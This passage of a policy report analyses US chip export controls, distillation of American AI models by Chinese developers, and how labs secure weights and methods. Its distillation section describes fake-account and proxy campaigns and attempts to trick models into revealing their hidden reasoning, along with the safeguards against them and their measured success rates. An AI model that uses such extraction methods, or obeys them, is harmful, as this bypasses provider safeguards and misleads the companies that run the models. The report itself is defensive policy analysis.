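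BIS measures that amount in total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The limit is 12 million and an H100 scores 15,832, so 758 H100s exceed it. With 16-bit arithmetic, a data centre at the limit performs at most 7.5×10^17 operations a second. If a training run achieved 40% of that, the estimated 4.2×10^24 FLOP for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking would take more than five months, and the 6.6×10^25 FLOP for GPT-5 would take seven years. The limit therefore rules out frontier training at a rented site. Developers could still run small experiments and serve users from several unconnected sites.

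The rule also covers chips already in foreign data centres. An operator that was serving Chinese customers above the limit has until 17 February 2027 to get permission, which BIS will decide case by case. Chip sellers must obtain the data centre's checks on its customers, including who ultimately owns them. If the data centre won't provide these, BIS presumes that the seller knew. A licence is also needed when someone else uses the chips to train a model for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

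Most advanced chip shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. BIS also made it harder for foreign factories to produce chips to Chinese designs and formally withdrew the Diffusion Rule (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

The rule has two weak points. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because the chips there haven't been exported, so a Chinese company could still rent them. Its legal basis is also open to challenge. BIS now says the 2023 wording already banned renting, which contradicts its earlier advice. It had also supported a bill to give it this power, which suggests it doubted it had the power already. WilmerHale adds that, by BIS's account, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule,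 a sign of disagreement within the government.

### The first reported effects

Zhipu's delay in releasing GLM-5.5 is weaker evidence that chips are the constraint than Tom's Hardware made it seem. Tom's Hardware blamed the delay on reduced access to chips, based on a Reuters report that appeared in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Zhipu had planned to release the model in November, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had partly held it up. The same person said the new rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But the rule was a week old when Reuters reported this, so it can hardly explain why the model was already late.

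Moonshot is a better test because it trains on rented chips and prefers overseas providers. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all overseas access, and that capacity inside China couldn't make up the difference. That might delay Kimi K4 to the middle of 2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. It is now looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

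These forecasts come from unnamed people and assume a complete cut-off, but BIS may still grant licences. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects the effects to differ between companies. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei to use its chips.

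The evidence of idle data centres is thinner. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, a Bloomberg story, relies on Ronit Jain, whose start-up is building an exchange for computing capacity. He says Asian providers that had counted on Chinese customers are trying to sell their spare capacity to American ones. His company's index shows the hourly price of an Nvidia B300 falling from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. But the price had already begun to fall in October, before BIS issued the rule, and it was still 58% higher than a year earlier. A glut large enough to leave many chips idle should have pushed the price down further.

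### What Congress may add

The rule appeared as support in Congress for tighter controls was growing. Senator Jim Banks had put his AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. The version that the House passed had no such provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip bills to the final package, Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported the next day.

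| Bill | Main effect |
|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Blocks sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restricts remote access |
| Chip Security Act | Directs the Commerce Department to require a way of tracking exported AI chips or monitoring stocks of them |
| MATCH Act | Tightens limits on chipmaking machines, first by negotiating with allies and then by applying US rules abroad |

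None of the three was law at that point. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century, and the administration could still lobby for changes. The text had also been changing. Lau and colleagues described a permanent ban in a November draft of the AI OVERWATCH Act, while Eastland reports an 18-month ban. An earlier draft would have barred foreign firms such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the later text would allow it with American permission. Anthropic had wanted tighter limits on servicing.

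The AI OVERWATCH Act could put the rental restrictions on firmer legal ground. The Chip Security Act addresses smuggling and includes a tracking requirement that Nvidia and other companies had called untested and possibly infeasible. Days before senators questioned Huang at a hearing, Nvidia said it would require smaller cloud companies abroad to use Nvidia's own tracking software.

### Two readings of DeepSeek R1

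DeepSeek released R1 more than two years after the first controls. Critics said the controls had clearly failed, since DeepSeek had either obtained the chips anyway or managed without them. Supporters answered that the rules hadn't yet had time to work. Amodei wrote that DeepSeek's H800s had probably reached China before BIS banned them in October 2023, that its H20s were still legal, and that it had very likely obtained other chips by smuggling.

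The supporters' reading fits R1 better. DeepSeek trained the underlying model on H800s, which have nearly the full computing power of the H100, so it had good chips. A company can also keep using a chip for years after a ban on further sales.

That defence weakens with time, however. Frontier training compute grows about 5-fold a year, so by July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, frontier training needed more than 80 times as much as in October 2023. Chips from before the ban can't account for much of K3, so Moonshot must have relied mainly on newer chips, such as rented or smuggled ones, or on better methods. The critics' reading was premature in January 2025, but it describes 2026 rather well. Chinese developers stayed close to the frontier partly because the controls left them a legal way to use the best chips.

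### How tightly the controls bind

Chinese executives say that a lack of chips holds them back. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. He has a reason to say so, since he wants to buy chips, but Chinese companies' behaviour supports him. Moonshot, for example, paused new subscriptions while it added servers, according to Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*.

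The prices Chinese buyers paid are better evidence of the controls' effect. Between 2024 and the 2025 restriction, they imported almost $18 billion of H20s, which provided only about 220,000 H100-equivalents. That is about $82,000 for the computing power of one H100, which cost about $25,000 in one of Epoch AI's smuggling cases. Smuggled chips may resell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, but they were still cheaper than H20s for the same computing power. The H20 is better suited to running models than training them, so buyers who wanted to run models got better value from it. Even so, a price about three times as high matches Aschenbrenner's guess about the effect of the controls.

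Huawei can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, or about 1% to 2% of American production. Huawei's best chips are also weaker than Nvidia's by a factor of five to eight. Its large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

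Those percentages understate what Huawei could do for a single developer. By BIS's measure, a B300 is worth 3.4 H100s, so even the lower estimate comes to about 210,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak performance, those chips could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 70 days. This assumes that one company gets the entire year's output and that the chips work together reliably for more than two months, and Triolo regards long, stable runs on Huawei systems as unproven. But the calculation supports CSIS's warning that one well-supplied laboratory matters more than a national total.

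The formula for a lead gives a rough estimate of how many months the leaks take off it. The table uses ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents as China's total and assumes that effective compute grows 15-fold a year on both sides.

| If | China's computing power would be | The US lead would be |
|---|---|---|
| all the chips with licences by May 2026 had arrived | 31% higher | about 1 month shorter |
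| smugglers had brought in nothing | 24% lower | about 1 month longer |
| Chinese companies had rented nothing abroad | 23% lower | about 1 month longer |
| there had been no smuggling and no renting | 47% lower | about 3 months longer |

Three months is a large share of the average seven-month gap, but well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for. The table also treats China as one developer with one pool of chips. Moonshot's own forecast of a six-month delay matches the formula's result for a company that loses about three-quarters of its effective compute, which is plausible for one that trains mostly on rented machines. If the controls slowed the growth of China's compute as well as shrinking its current stock, their effect on the lead would grow each year.

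Chinese developers' lower revenue could also explain their chip shortage. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, so they would probably own fewer chips even if the US allowed every sale. Nobody has separated the effects of lower revenue and export controls. But companies short of money would not have paid triple for H20s if they could have bought H100s at the normal price, so the controls clearly raised Chinese developers' costs.

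### What the controls cost

Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in the three months to October 2026. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. Losing Chinese sales hurts Nvidia less while chips are scarce, because other customers can buy the chips China doesn't, and the rise in rental prices over the past year suggests that they will. ASML is more exposed because it sells its machines to a small number of chipmakers.

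Southeast Asia bears much of the cost of the rental rule. Banks and other lenders have provided $48 billion in syndicated loans for data centres there since 2023, and local banks are the largest known group of lenders. Since the rule appeared, lenders have delayed a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, which serves ByteDance in Malaysia, and frozen several smaller ones, according to VietNamNet's *Hàng loạt dự án trung tâm dữ liệu Đông Nam Á*. One cloud executive complained that "no one knows how to apply for this license", in a *Financial Times* report relayed by Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*. American-owned data centres in the region do not need the new shipping licences, so local firms can fairly complain that a security rule also favours their competitors.

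There was also a case for leaving the rental market open. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested that renting lets Washington see what Chinese companies are doing, keeps American suppliers in the market and gives the United States leverage, because it can threaten to withdraw access. The November rule gives up part of that leverage, though case-by-case licences keep some of it. China has leverage too, since it dominates the supply of rare earths, and its trade truce with Washington expires on 10 January 2027.

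The strongest objection to the controls is that they push China to do without American chips. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee in April 2026 that Beijing was aggressively pursuing self-sufficiency in semiconductors. He expects the new restrictions to widen the gap in the near term and then to make China's industry less vulnerable to foreign supply cuts. The evidence for the near-term effect is stronger. Zhipu and DeepSeek have started adapting to Huawei's hardware, but Chinese AI chips compete with phone and car chips for limited capacity at SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Epoch AI expects Huawei to fall further behind Nvidia until at least 2028.

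If more Chinese developers train on Huawei's chips, rules on selling and renting out Nvidia's chips will affect them less. Washington would then have to rely on its controls over chipmaking machines and advanced memory, which limit how many chips Huawei can make. Those controls depend on the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, whose companies supply most of that equipment and memory, so disputes with these allies could do more harm than lost sales.

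## How much distillation passes on to a rival

Controls on chips and chipmaking machines limit what a Chinese developer can build, but they don't stop it from asking an American model questions and training its own model on the answers. American companies spent much of 2026 trying to prevent this. There is now strong evidence that Chinese developers do it on a large scale, but how much their models gain from it is far less certain.

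### How a rival learns from a model's answers

Distillation began as a way to make small models. In the version that three Google researchers published in 2015, a small "student" model learned to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" gave to every possible answer. A customer of a commercial model normally sees only the text it produces, so a rival has to train on the text. For each token in the teacher's answer, training reduces

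loss = −log p

where p is the probability that the student gave to that token. If the student gave it 10%, the loss is 2.3, and raising that to 50% cuts the loss to 0.7. Pre-training does the same thing with web pages. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, therefore treats distillation mainly as a way of making training data. She heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

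The rival first needs prompts, usually thousands of variations on a skill it wants. Some companies use real conversations instead. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and the phone maker Xiaomi fed their own users' conversations to Claude, Anthropic's model. DeepSeek and Moonshot sometimes passed Claude's answers back to customers who thought they were using a Chinese model. This also leaked information to Anthropic, which could see the strategy of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme.

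The rival then collects the answers and, if it can, the reasoning behind them. This reasoning, called the chain of thought, often contains steps that the answer omits. American companies hide it and show customers a summary, so several campaigns tried to trick the models into revealing it. Next, the rival removes mistakes and cleans up the text, which it can also have the teacher do. Anthropic attributes over 3 million exchanges in ten days to Zhipu and says most were used to clean material Zhipu had already collected. Finally, the rival trains the student on the result.

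A frontier model can also work as a grader. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and a program can test code but can't judge a legal argument. DeepSeek had Claude score answers against written criteria. With this method, the student learns from its own attempts, getting only scores from the teacher. Other companies used Claude as a research assistant: Alibaba had it help build training environments and study model designs, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. In all these uses, the student need not be trained on the teacher's text, and from outside the activity looks much like the software work that Anthropic's ordinary customers do.

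A rival can learn from the teacher model's answers without its weights or recipe, because the answers are examples of the skill that the recipe produced. But the rival needs a capable student model. Toner points out that distillation works only as part of a larger training process and can't be used to steal a model wholesale. The rival still has to pre-train a base model, run reinforcement learning and serve its users, all of which take chips.

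### The campaigns of 2026

Three American companies made accusations of distillation in February 2026. In a memo quoted by Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek staff had "developed code to access U.S. AI models and obtain outputs for distillation". Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models. The most detailed report, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), describes about 24,000 fake accounts and over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used proxy services that resell access through networks of fake accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

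The reported numbers soon grew. In June, Anthropic accused people affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. By September, Anthropic had put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. OpenAI found a similar case in July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests in two days to try to extract hidden reasoning. It later linked the pattern to over 15,000 users and attributed a core group to people associated with Moonshot, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. OpenAI did not say how many of the requests succeeded.

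Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses and request data, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Nobody outside the company has published a check of Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. The best independent evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company filings and job advertisements, which found that distillation of American models had spread from research into ordinary industrial use (published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). That shows the practice is common, but a researcher who trains on a model's answers hasn't necessarily used a false account to get them.

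The strongest official claim is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory that the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI issued in September. It names six companies and calls distillation "the core" of their development strategy. Some of its details are hard to accept as written. It lists GPT-5 among the sources for DeepSeek's R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 seven months after R1, so this is possible only if the agencies mean later updates of the DeepSeek models. Its list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

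The agencies also write that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt on Fable that Zhipu gave up. Even if the agencies are right, Fable 5's answers could have shaped only the last stage of K3's training, not its pre-training, because Fable 5 appeared only weeks before Moonshot announced K3 in July.

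Moonshot denied in July that K3 came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. The Chinese government called the September claims "unfounded accusations" and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. In private talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitments.

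The fullest Chinese reply is Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). It first complains of a double standard, since Stanford and Berkeley researchers built the models Alpaca and Vicuna on the outputs of GPT models and nobody called it theft. Anthropic's accusation is also awkward because the company paid authors $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit that accused it of downloading about 500,000 of their books from pirate libraries, according to Fortune (2026). The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it has no bearing on how much the Chinese models gained from distillation.

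The Fudan analysis argues that distillation can't transfer a model's design or running efficiency, the areas where DeepSeek made its best-known advances. A teacher model's answers contain no information about how to arrange the student's weights. But a developer could design an original model and still rely on distillation for its training data.

### How large the harvest is

A rough calculation can compare the text gathered through distillation with a full pre-training set. It assumes that each exchange yields 2,000 tokens of usable text, a page or two of reasoning, and that the pre-training set contains 10 trillion tokens, as in the first section's example. That size fits Toner's description of "multi-trillion-word" collections. The exchange counts come from Anthropic and cover only traffic to Claude.

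| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Tokens | Share of a training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 302 billion | 3% |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 46 billion | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 24 billion | 0.2% |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 7 billion | 0.07% |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 0.8 billion | 0.008% |

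The figure of 2,000 tokens per exchange is a guess. The US agencies describe "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges", which suggests about 1,000 each, but long coding sessions could yield far more. At 10,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's share would be 15%. Some exchanges were also used for cleaning, grading or engineering help and may have produced no training text.

Even the largest harvest is therefore small next to a pre-training set, but it is more valuable than its size suggests because harvested answers replace the worked examples that a developer would otherwise buy from contractors or generate itself. If the teacher's output costs $25 per million tokens, Alibaba's 302 billion tokens would cost about $7.5 million, not counting the text it sent in. Paying people $10 for each of 151 million worked answers would cost about $1.5 billion. No developer would order that many,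 but the difference in price explains the appeal of harvesting.

Training on the harvest also takes little compute. At six operations per weight per token, a model with 100 billion weights would need about 1.8×10^23 FLOP to train on 302 billion tokens. A rented site at the limit in the November 2026 chip rule could do this in about a week. Anthropic's argument that chip controls would hinder distillation is therefore only partly right, because the teacher model runs on American chips and the student model can be trained on a cluster small enough to need no licence. Chip controls mainly hinder training the base model, which takes far more compute. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, took about 23 times as much compute to train as training on this harvest would.

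### What the student gains

The number of exchanges shows how much effort the companies made, but not how much their models improved. Anthropic says that in its own research distillation gave "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Anthropic, which wants tighter rules, does not say how large the uplift was.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a more informative experiment, which tested how much hacking ability passes from teacher to student. All the students started from the same pre-trained model and learned from a teacher's work on coding and defensive security. One group saw the answers, summaries of the reasoning and the teacher's use of tools, as a customer normally would. The other group saw the exact reasoning. After this first stage, students that had seen the exact reasoning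 generally did better on hacking tests. After further training by reinforcement learning, they stayed ahead only with the most computing power tested per answer. With less, the students that had seen only summaries did better, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

Both groups learned from the teacher, so the experiment measures how much hidden reasoning adds to distillation, not how much distillation improves a model. The result also suggests that hiding the reasoning gives limited protection, because much of the benefit remains in the output every customer can see. OpenAI is more optimistic and concludes that protecting reasoning may limit the transfer of hacking skills.

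Opinions on the overall effect differ widely. The US agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central to Chinese progress. Toner told senators in April that it was "unlikely" to be the sole or even the primary factor, and that public information couldn't show how significant it was. The larger numbers came out after she spoke, but they measure traffic, so her second point still holds. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, notes that a teacher's outputs can interact unpredictably with a student's earlier training and don't always help. It adds that reinforcement learning may gain little from distillation. The use of Claude as a grader weakens that last point, since reinforcement learning needs good grading.

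In the earlier comparison, Chinese models matched GPT-5 about seven months sooner than normal growth in compute would explain. That gap is a rough ceiling on how much time distillation saved in that case. Other causes probably contributed, so the true figure is likely to be lower, and nothing published so far rules out a much lower one.

### Can a student pass its teacher?

A student trained only to imitate its teacher has little chance of surpassing it, because it learns the teacher's mistakes too. Filtering improves its chances on tasks where a program can check the answer. If a teacher solves a hard coding problem 30% of the time, a rival that collects eight answers and tests each one has a 94% chance of finding at least one that works. Training the student on only the working answers could make it more reliable than the teacher on such problems. A rival can also take different skills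 from different teachers and then add its own reinforcement learning.

A student model can surpass a particular teacher, at least on some skills, but surpassing the company that made the teacher is much harder. That company can filter its own model's answers in the same way, with more chips and full access to the model's reasoning. It also has a head start, because a student has to be trained and tested before release, even if its developer can switch teachers in a day, as MiniMax could. Rivals also can't distill a model that nobody outside the company can use. Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts on Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it has kept from the general public. If a company used a model privately for three months and a rival then took three months to train on its answers, the rival would be at least six months behind in the skills it copied.

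### What the companies can block

The main defence against distillation is to protect the reasoning. Anthropic's models now summarise their reasoning before they answer. New accounts can't edit earlier parts of a conversation to make a model reveal its reasoning. A two-stage filter screens for attempts to extract reasoning, and the company bans, limits or charges accounts that keep trying.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data that distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. A 90% cut would still leave about 15 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, nearly as many as in all three February campaigns combined. If Anthropic is right that even fewer exchanges are enough, a 90% cut might not remove much of the benefit of distillation.

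OpenAI reports larger reductions. Automated attackers trying to recover reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning in the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. At the rates for earlier requests, a campaign of 16,000 requests would recover reasoning about 8,600 times before the change and 32 times after. These results come from the companies' own tests. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long its defences will last against new techniques.

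Distillers can also switch to another company's model. Zhipu's staff gave up on Fable because of its safeguards against hacking requests and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they judged easier to use. After Anthropic's October measures, DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their latest models. That report rests on anonymous sources, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) warns that no public technical evidence confirms it. If the report is true, Anthropic's measures mostly moved the distillation to a competitor. Because distillers can switch in this way, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information on distillation in the spring through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

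A company's own defences cannot stop a rival from buying transcripts that somebody else has already collected. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, singles out these purchases as the hardest route to stop. SenseTime bought exchanges from data vendors, according to Anthropic, and MiniMax ran its own proxy service through a shell company that offered only American models.

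Measures against distillation also harm some honest customers. Anthropic says its filter's false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, so it could wrongly block up to 1,000 of every million legitimate requests. Since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, including those of legitimate users. Several developers had to change their software to fit the new limits, and people whose accounts look suspicious may have to prove their identity. The US agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly when they suspect distillation. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing it, which seems a poor trade-off for anyone using the model in medicine or engineering. Toner warns that many ways of restricting access will also flag normal commercial use.

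### What governments can do

American law offers no simple remedy because no court has clearly decided whether a model's answers are protected intellectual property. The table lists the main measures that the US government has taken or analysts have proposed.

| Measure | What it can reach | Limits and costs |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo NSTM-4, 23 April 2026 | Has agencies and companies share intelligence and coordinate defences | Only proposes to explore penalties |
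| H.R. 8283, which a House committee advanced on 22 April | Extraction of key features from closed American models | Could catch researchers who train on outputs, depending on how officials define extraction |
| Entity List (proposed for more developers) | Sales of controlled American goods, including chips, to named companies | Misses rented chips and new subsidiaries |
| Protecting American Intellectual Property Act (proposed) | Developers and the proxy services that help them | Requires treating answers as trade secrets, which is a new legal theory |
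| Emergency sanctions order (proposed) | Cloud rentals and individual staff, then all dealings with a company | Disrupts businesses that use Chinese models and invites retaliation |

Just Security argues that companies' defences alone won't deter distillers, who risk little more than losing some accounts. It recommends staged penalties, starting with the Entity List, with clear conditions for lifting them. The first stage has a discouraging record. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic says Zhipu was harvesting Claude's reasoning in the summer of 2026. The listing wasn't a punishment for distillation, so the case isn't a clean test. But Zhipu had less to lose from a second listing, and it kept releasing strong models.

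Sanctions on proxy services look more promising, because many developers share them. Anthropic found DeepSeek's and Xiaomi's requests passing through some of the same accounts that Alibaba used. Acting against one large proxy could therefore disrupt several campaigns. It would also do less damage to foreign businesses than blocking the developers. But proxies are easy to replace, as the companies have learned from banning proxy accounts.

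### The effect on chip controls and lab security

Distillation weakens both policies that try to preserve a lead. Chip controls limit how much compute a follower has, but a follower abroad can still get some of the benefit of the leader's compute by training on the answers of the leader's model. By the previous section's estimate, ending all smuggling and renting of chips would lengthen the American lead by about three months. If distillation is worth close to its ceiling of seven months, it could cancel that gain.

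Lab security doesn't stop distillation either. Even if a company vetted every employee and kept its weights and recipes secret, a customer could still collect its model's outputs. Lizzi Lee, an analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, told reporters that Washington may now have to treat the outputs of frontier models "as a form of technology transfer". Outputs are harder to control than chips because AI companies make their money by selling access to those outputs. Anthropic says it has already turned away trillions of tokens of traffic from suspected distillers and lost significant revenue by doing so, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*. A company could prevent distillation completely only by keeping its best model to itself, and it would then lose the income that pays for its chips.

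## Whether laboratories can keep their methods secret

Distillation gives a rival only part of what a model can do. A thief who copies the weights gets all of it, and a thief who learns how the developer trained the model can use the same methods to train another. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), examined how companies could prevent the theft of weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues at RAND (2026), extended the work to methods and found them harder to protect.

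### Guarding a file and guarding an idea

A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so a company can keep the few copies it needs on guarded servers and limit how fast data leaves them. At a limit of one megabyte a second, copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes would take 18 days, which gives the company time to notice. But a page of text describing a new training method would get out in a few thousandths of a second. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about such limits even for weights. Some thought them extremely useful, while others thought they wouldn't work and would get in the way of legitimate users.

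RAND points out that an engineer can carry a model's architecture out of the building in their head, without using a network. Methods are also stored in code, documents and chat messages, and on laptops, because many people need them to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways of stealing a method, including looking at a screen over someone's shoulder, coaxing details out of staff and recruiting former employees.

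Researchers have found no strong link between how valuable an idea is and how hard it is to steal. The transformer is one of the most valuable ideas in the field, yet its core is simple enough to leak in a conversation at a party. A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal because nobody can memorise it, but an engineer who helped build one could probably build another much faster.

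Guarding the weights protects some methods too, because stolen weights can reveal part of how the developer built the model.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attackers into five groups by their people, money and time, and describes a security level (SL) that should stop each group.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of measures for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
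| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Password rules, a second login step |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Few staff with access, through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers of defence |
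| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Stored weights on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

The levels are cumulative, and strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. If an engineer leaves a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected machine, the guards at the data centre can't protect that copy.

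The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for a rivalry between states, because the most capable countries can each run SL4-type operations more than 100 times a year, by RAND's estimate. In 2024 RAND judged that no company could reach SL5 yet, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Specialists are still writing the detailed requirements for SL5, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a first revision.

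Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for methods, which match those for weights but add further measures. A company may choose different levels for the two, for example by protecting its weights against foreign intelligence services but its methods only against ordinary hackers.

### Where the leading laboratories stand

The 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3, though this is one commentator's estimate, not an audit. Anthropic has adopted some SL4 measures, such as letting only approved programs run. It also limits outgoing traffic, but it does so through its network, while SL4 requires limits in hardware. If the estimate is right, the companies can probably stop criminals but not a determined foreign intelligence service.

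Recent lapses suggest that even SL3 may overstate the laboratories' security. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. In March 2026 a badly configured website system at Anthropic revealed information about Mythos Preview, its strongest model at the time, and Anthropic later exposed the source code of its Claude Code application by mistake. In April an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview itself through an outside contractor's access. The essay doesn't report stolen weights in any of these incidents.

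The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even amateurs could exploit errors such as misconfigured systems and exposed passwords. A company with expensive defences against spies can therefore still lose secrets through carelessness.

An earlier review of company plans, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, found that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect its model weights against states, and expressed doubt that Anthropic was on track to do so. Google DeepMind planned to go no higher than SL4, and only for AI that could fully automate AI research at a competitive cost.

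### How long a secret lasts

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years, but they offer no measurements. The best-known case is still reasoning models, which they use as their example of an idea that rivals can easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025, without needing espionage. OpenAI must have had the method for some time before it released o1, so the secret lasted longer than the four months between the two releases.

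Later intervals are longer, at nine months for o3 and about eight for GPT-5, but they measure how long Chinese models took to match a score, which requires chips as well as methods. A follower that learned the method on the first day could still need months to train a model with it.

The formula for a lead shows what a secret's lifetime is worth. Suppose a follower adopts each of the leader's methods T months after the leader does. The follower's efficiency is then always what the leader's was T months earlier. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year and effective compute 15-fold, the part of the lead that comes from secrets is

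lead from secrets = T × log 3 / log 15 = 0.41 × T

The table also gives the result for 10-fold growth in efficiency, which raises the growth of effective compute to 50-fold.

| Months until the follower adopts a method | Lead from secrets at 3-fold growth | Lead from secrets at 10-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 months | 2.4 months |
| 9 | 3.7 months | 5.3 months |
| 15 | 6.1 months | 8.8 months |
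| 24 | 9.7 months | 14.1 months |

Keeping methods secret for four months adds less than three months to the lead on either estimate. The example in the first section gave the leader a 4-fold advantage in methods, worth about 6 months. If efficiency grows 3-fold a year, a leader would have to keep every method secret for 15 months to build that advantage, which is longer than Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4. At 10-fold growth, 7 months would be enough. The example may therefore overstate what secrets contribute, unless efficiency grows much faster than 3-fold a year.

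### The Linwei Ding case

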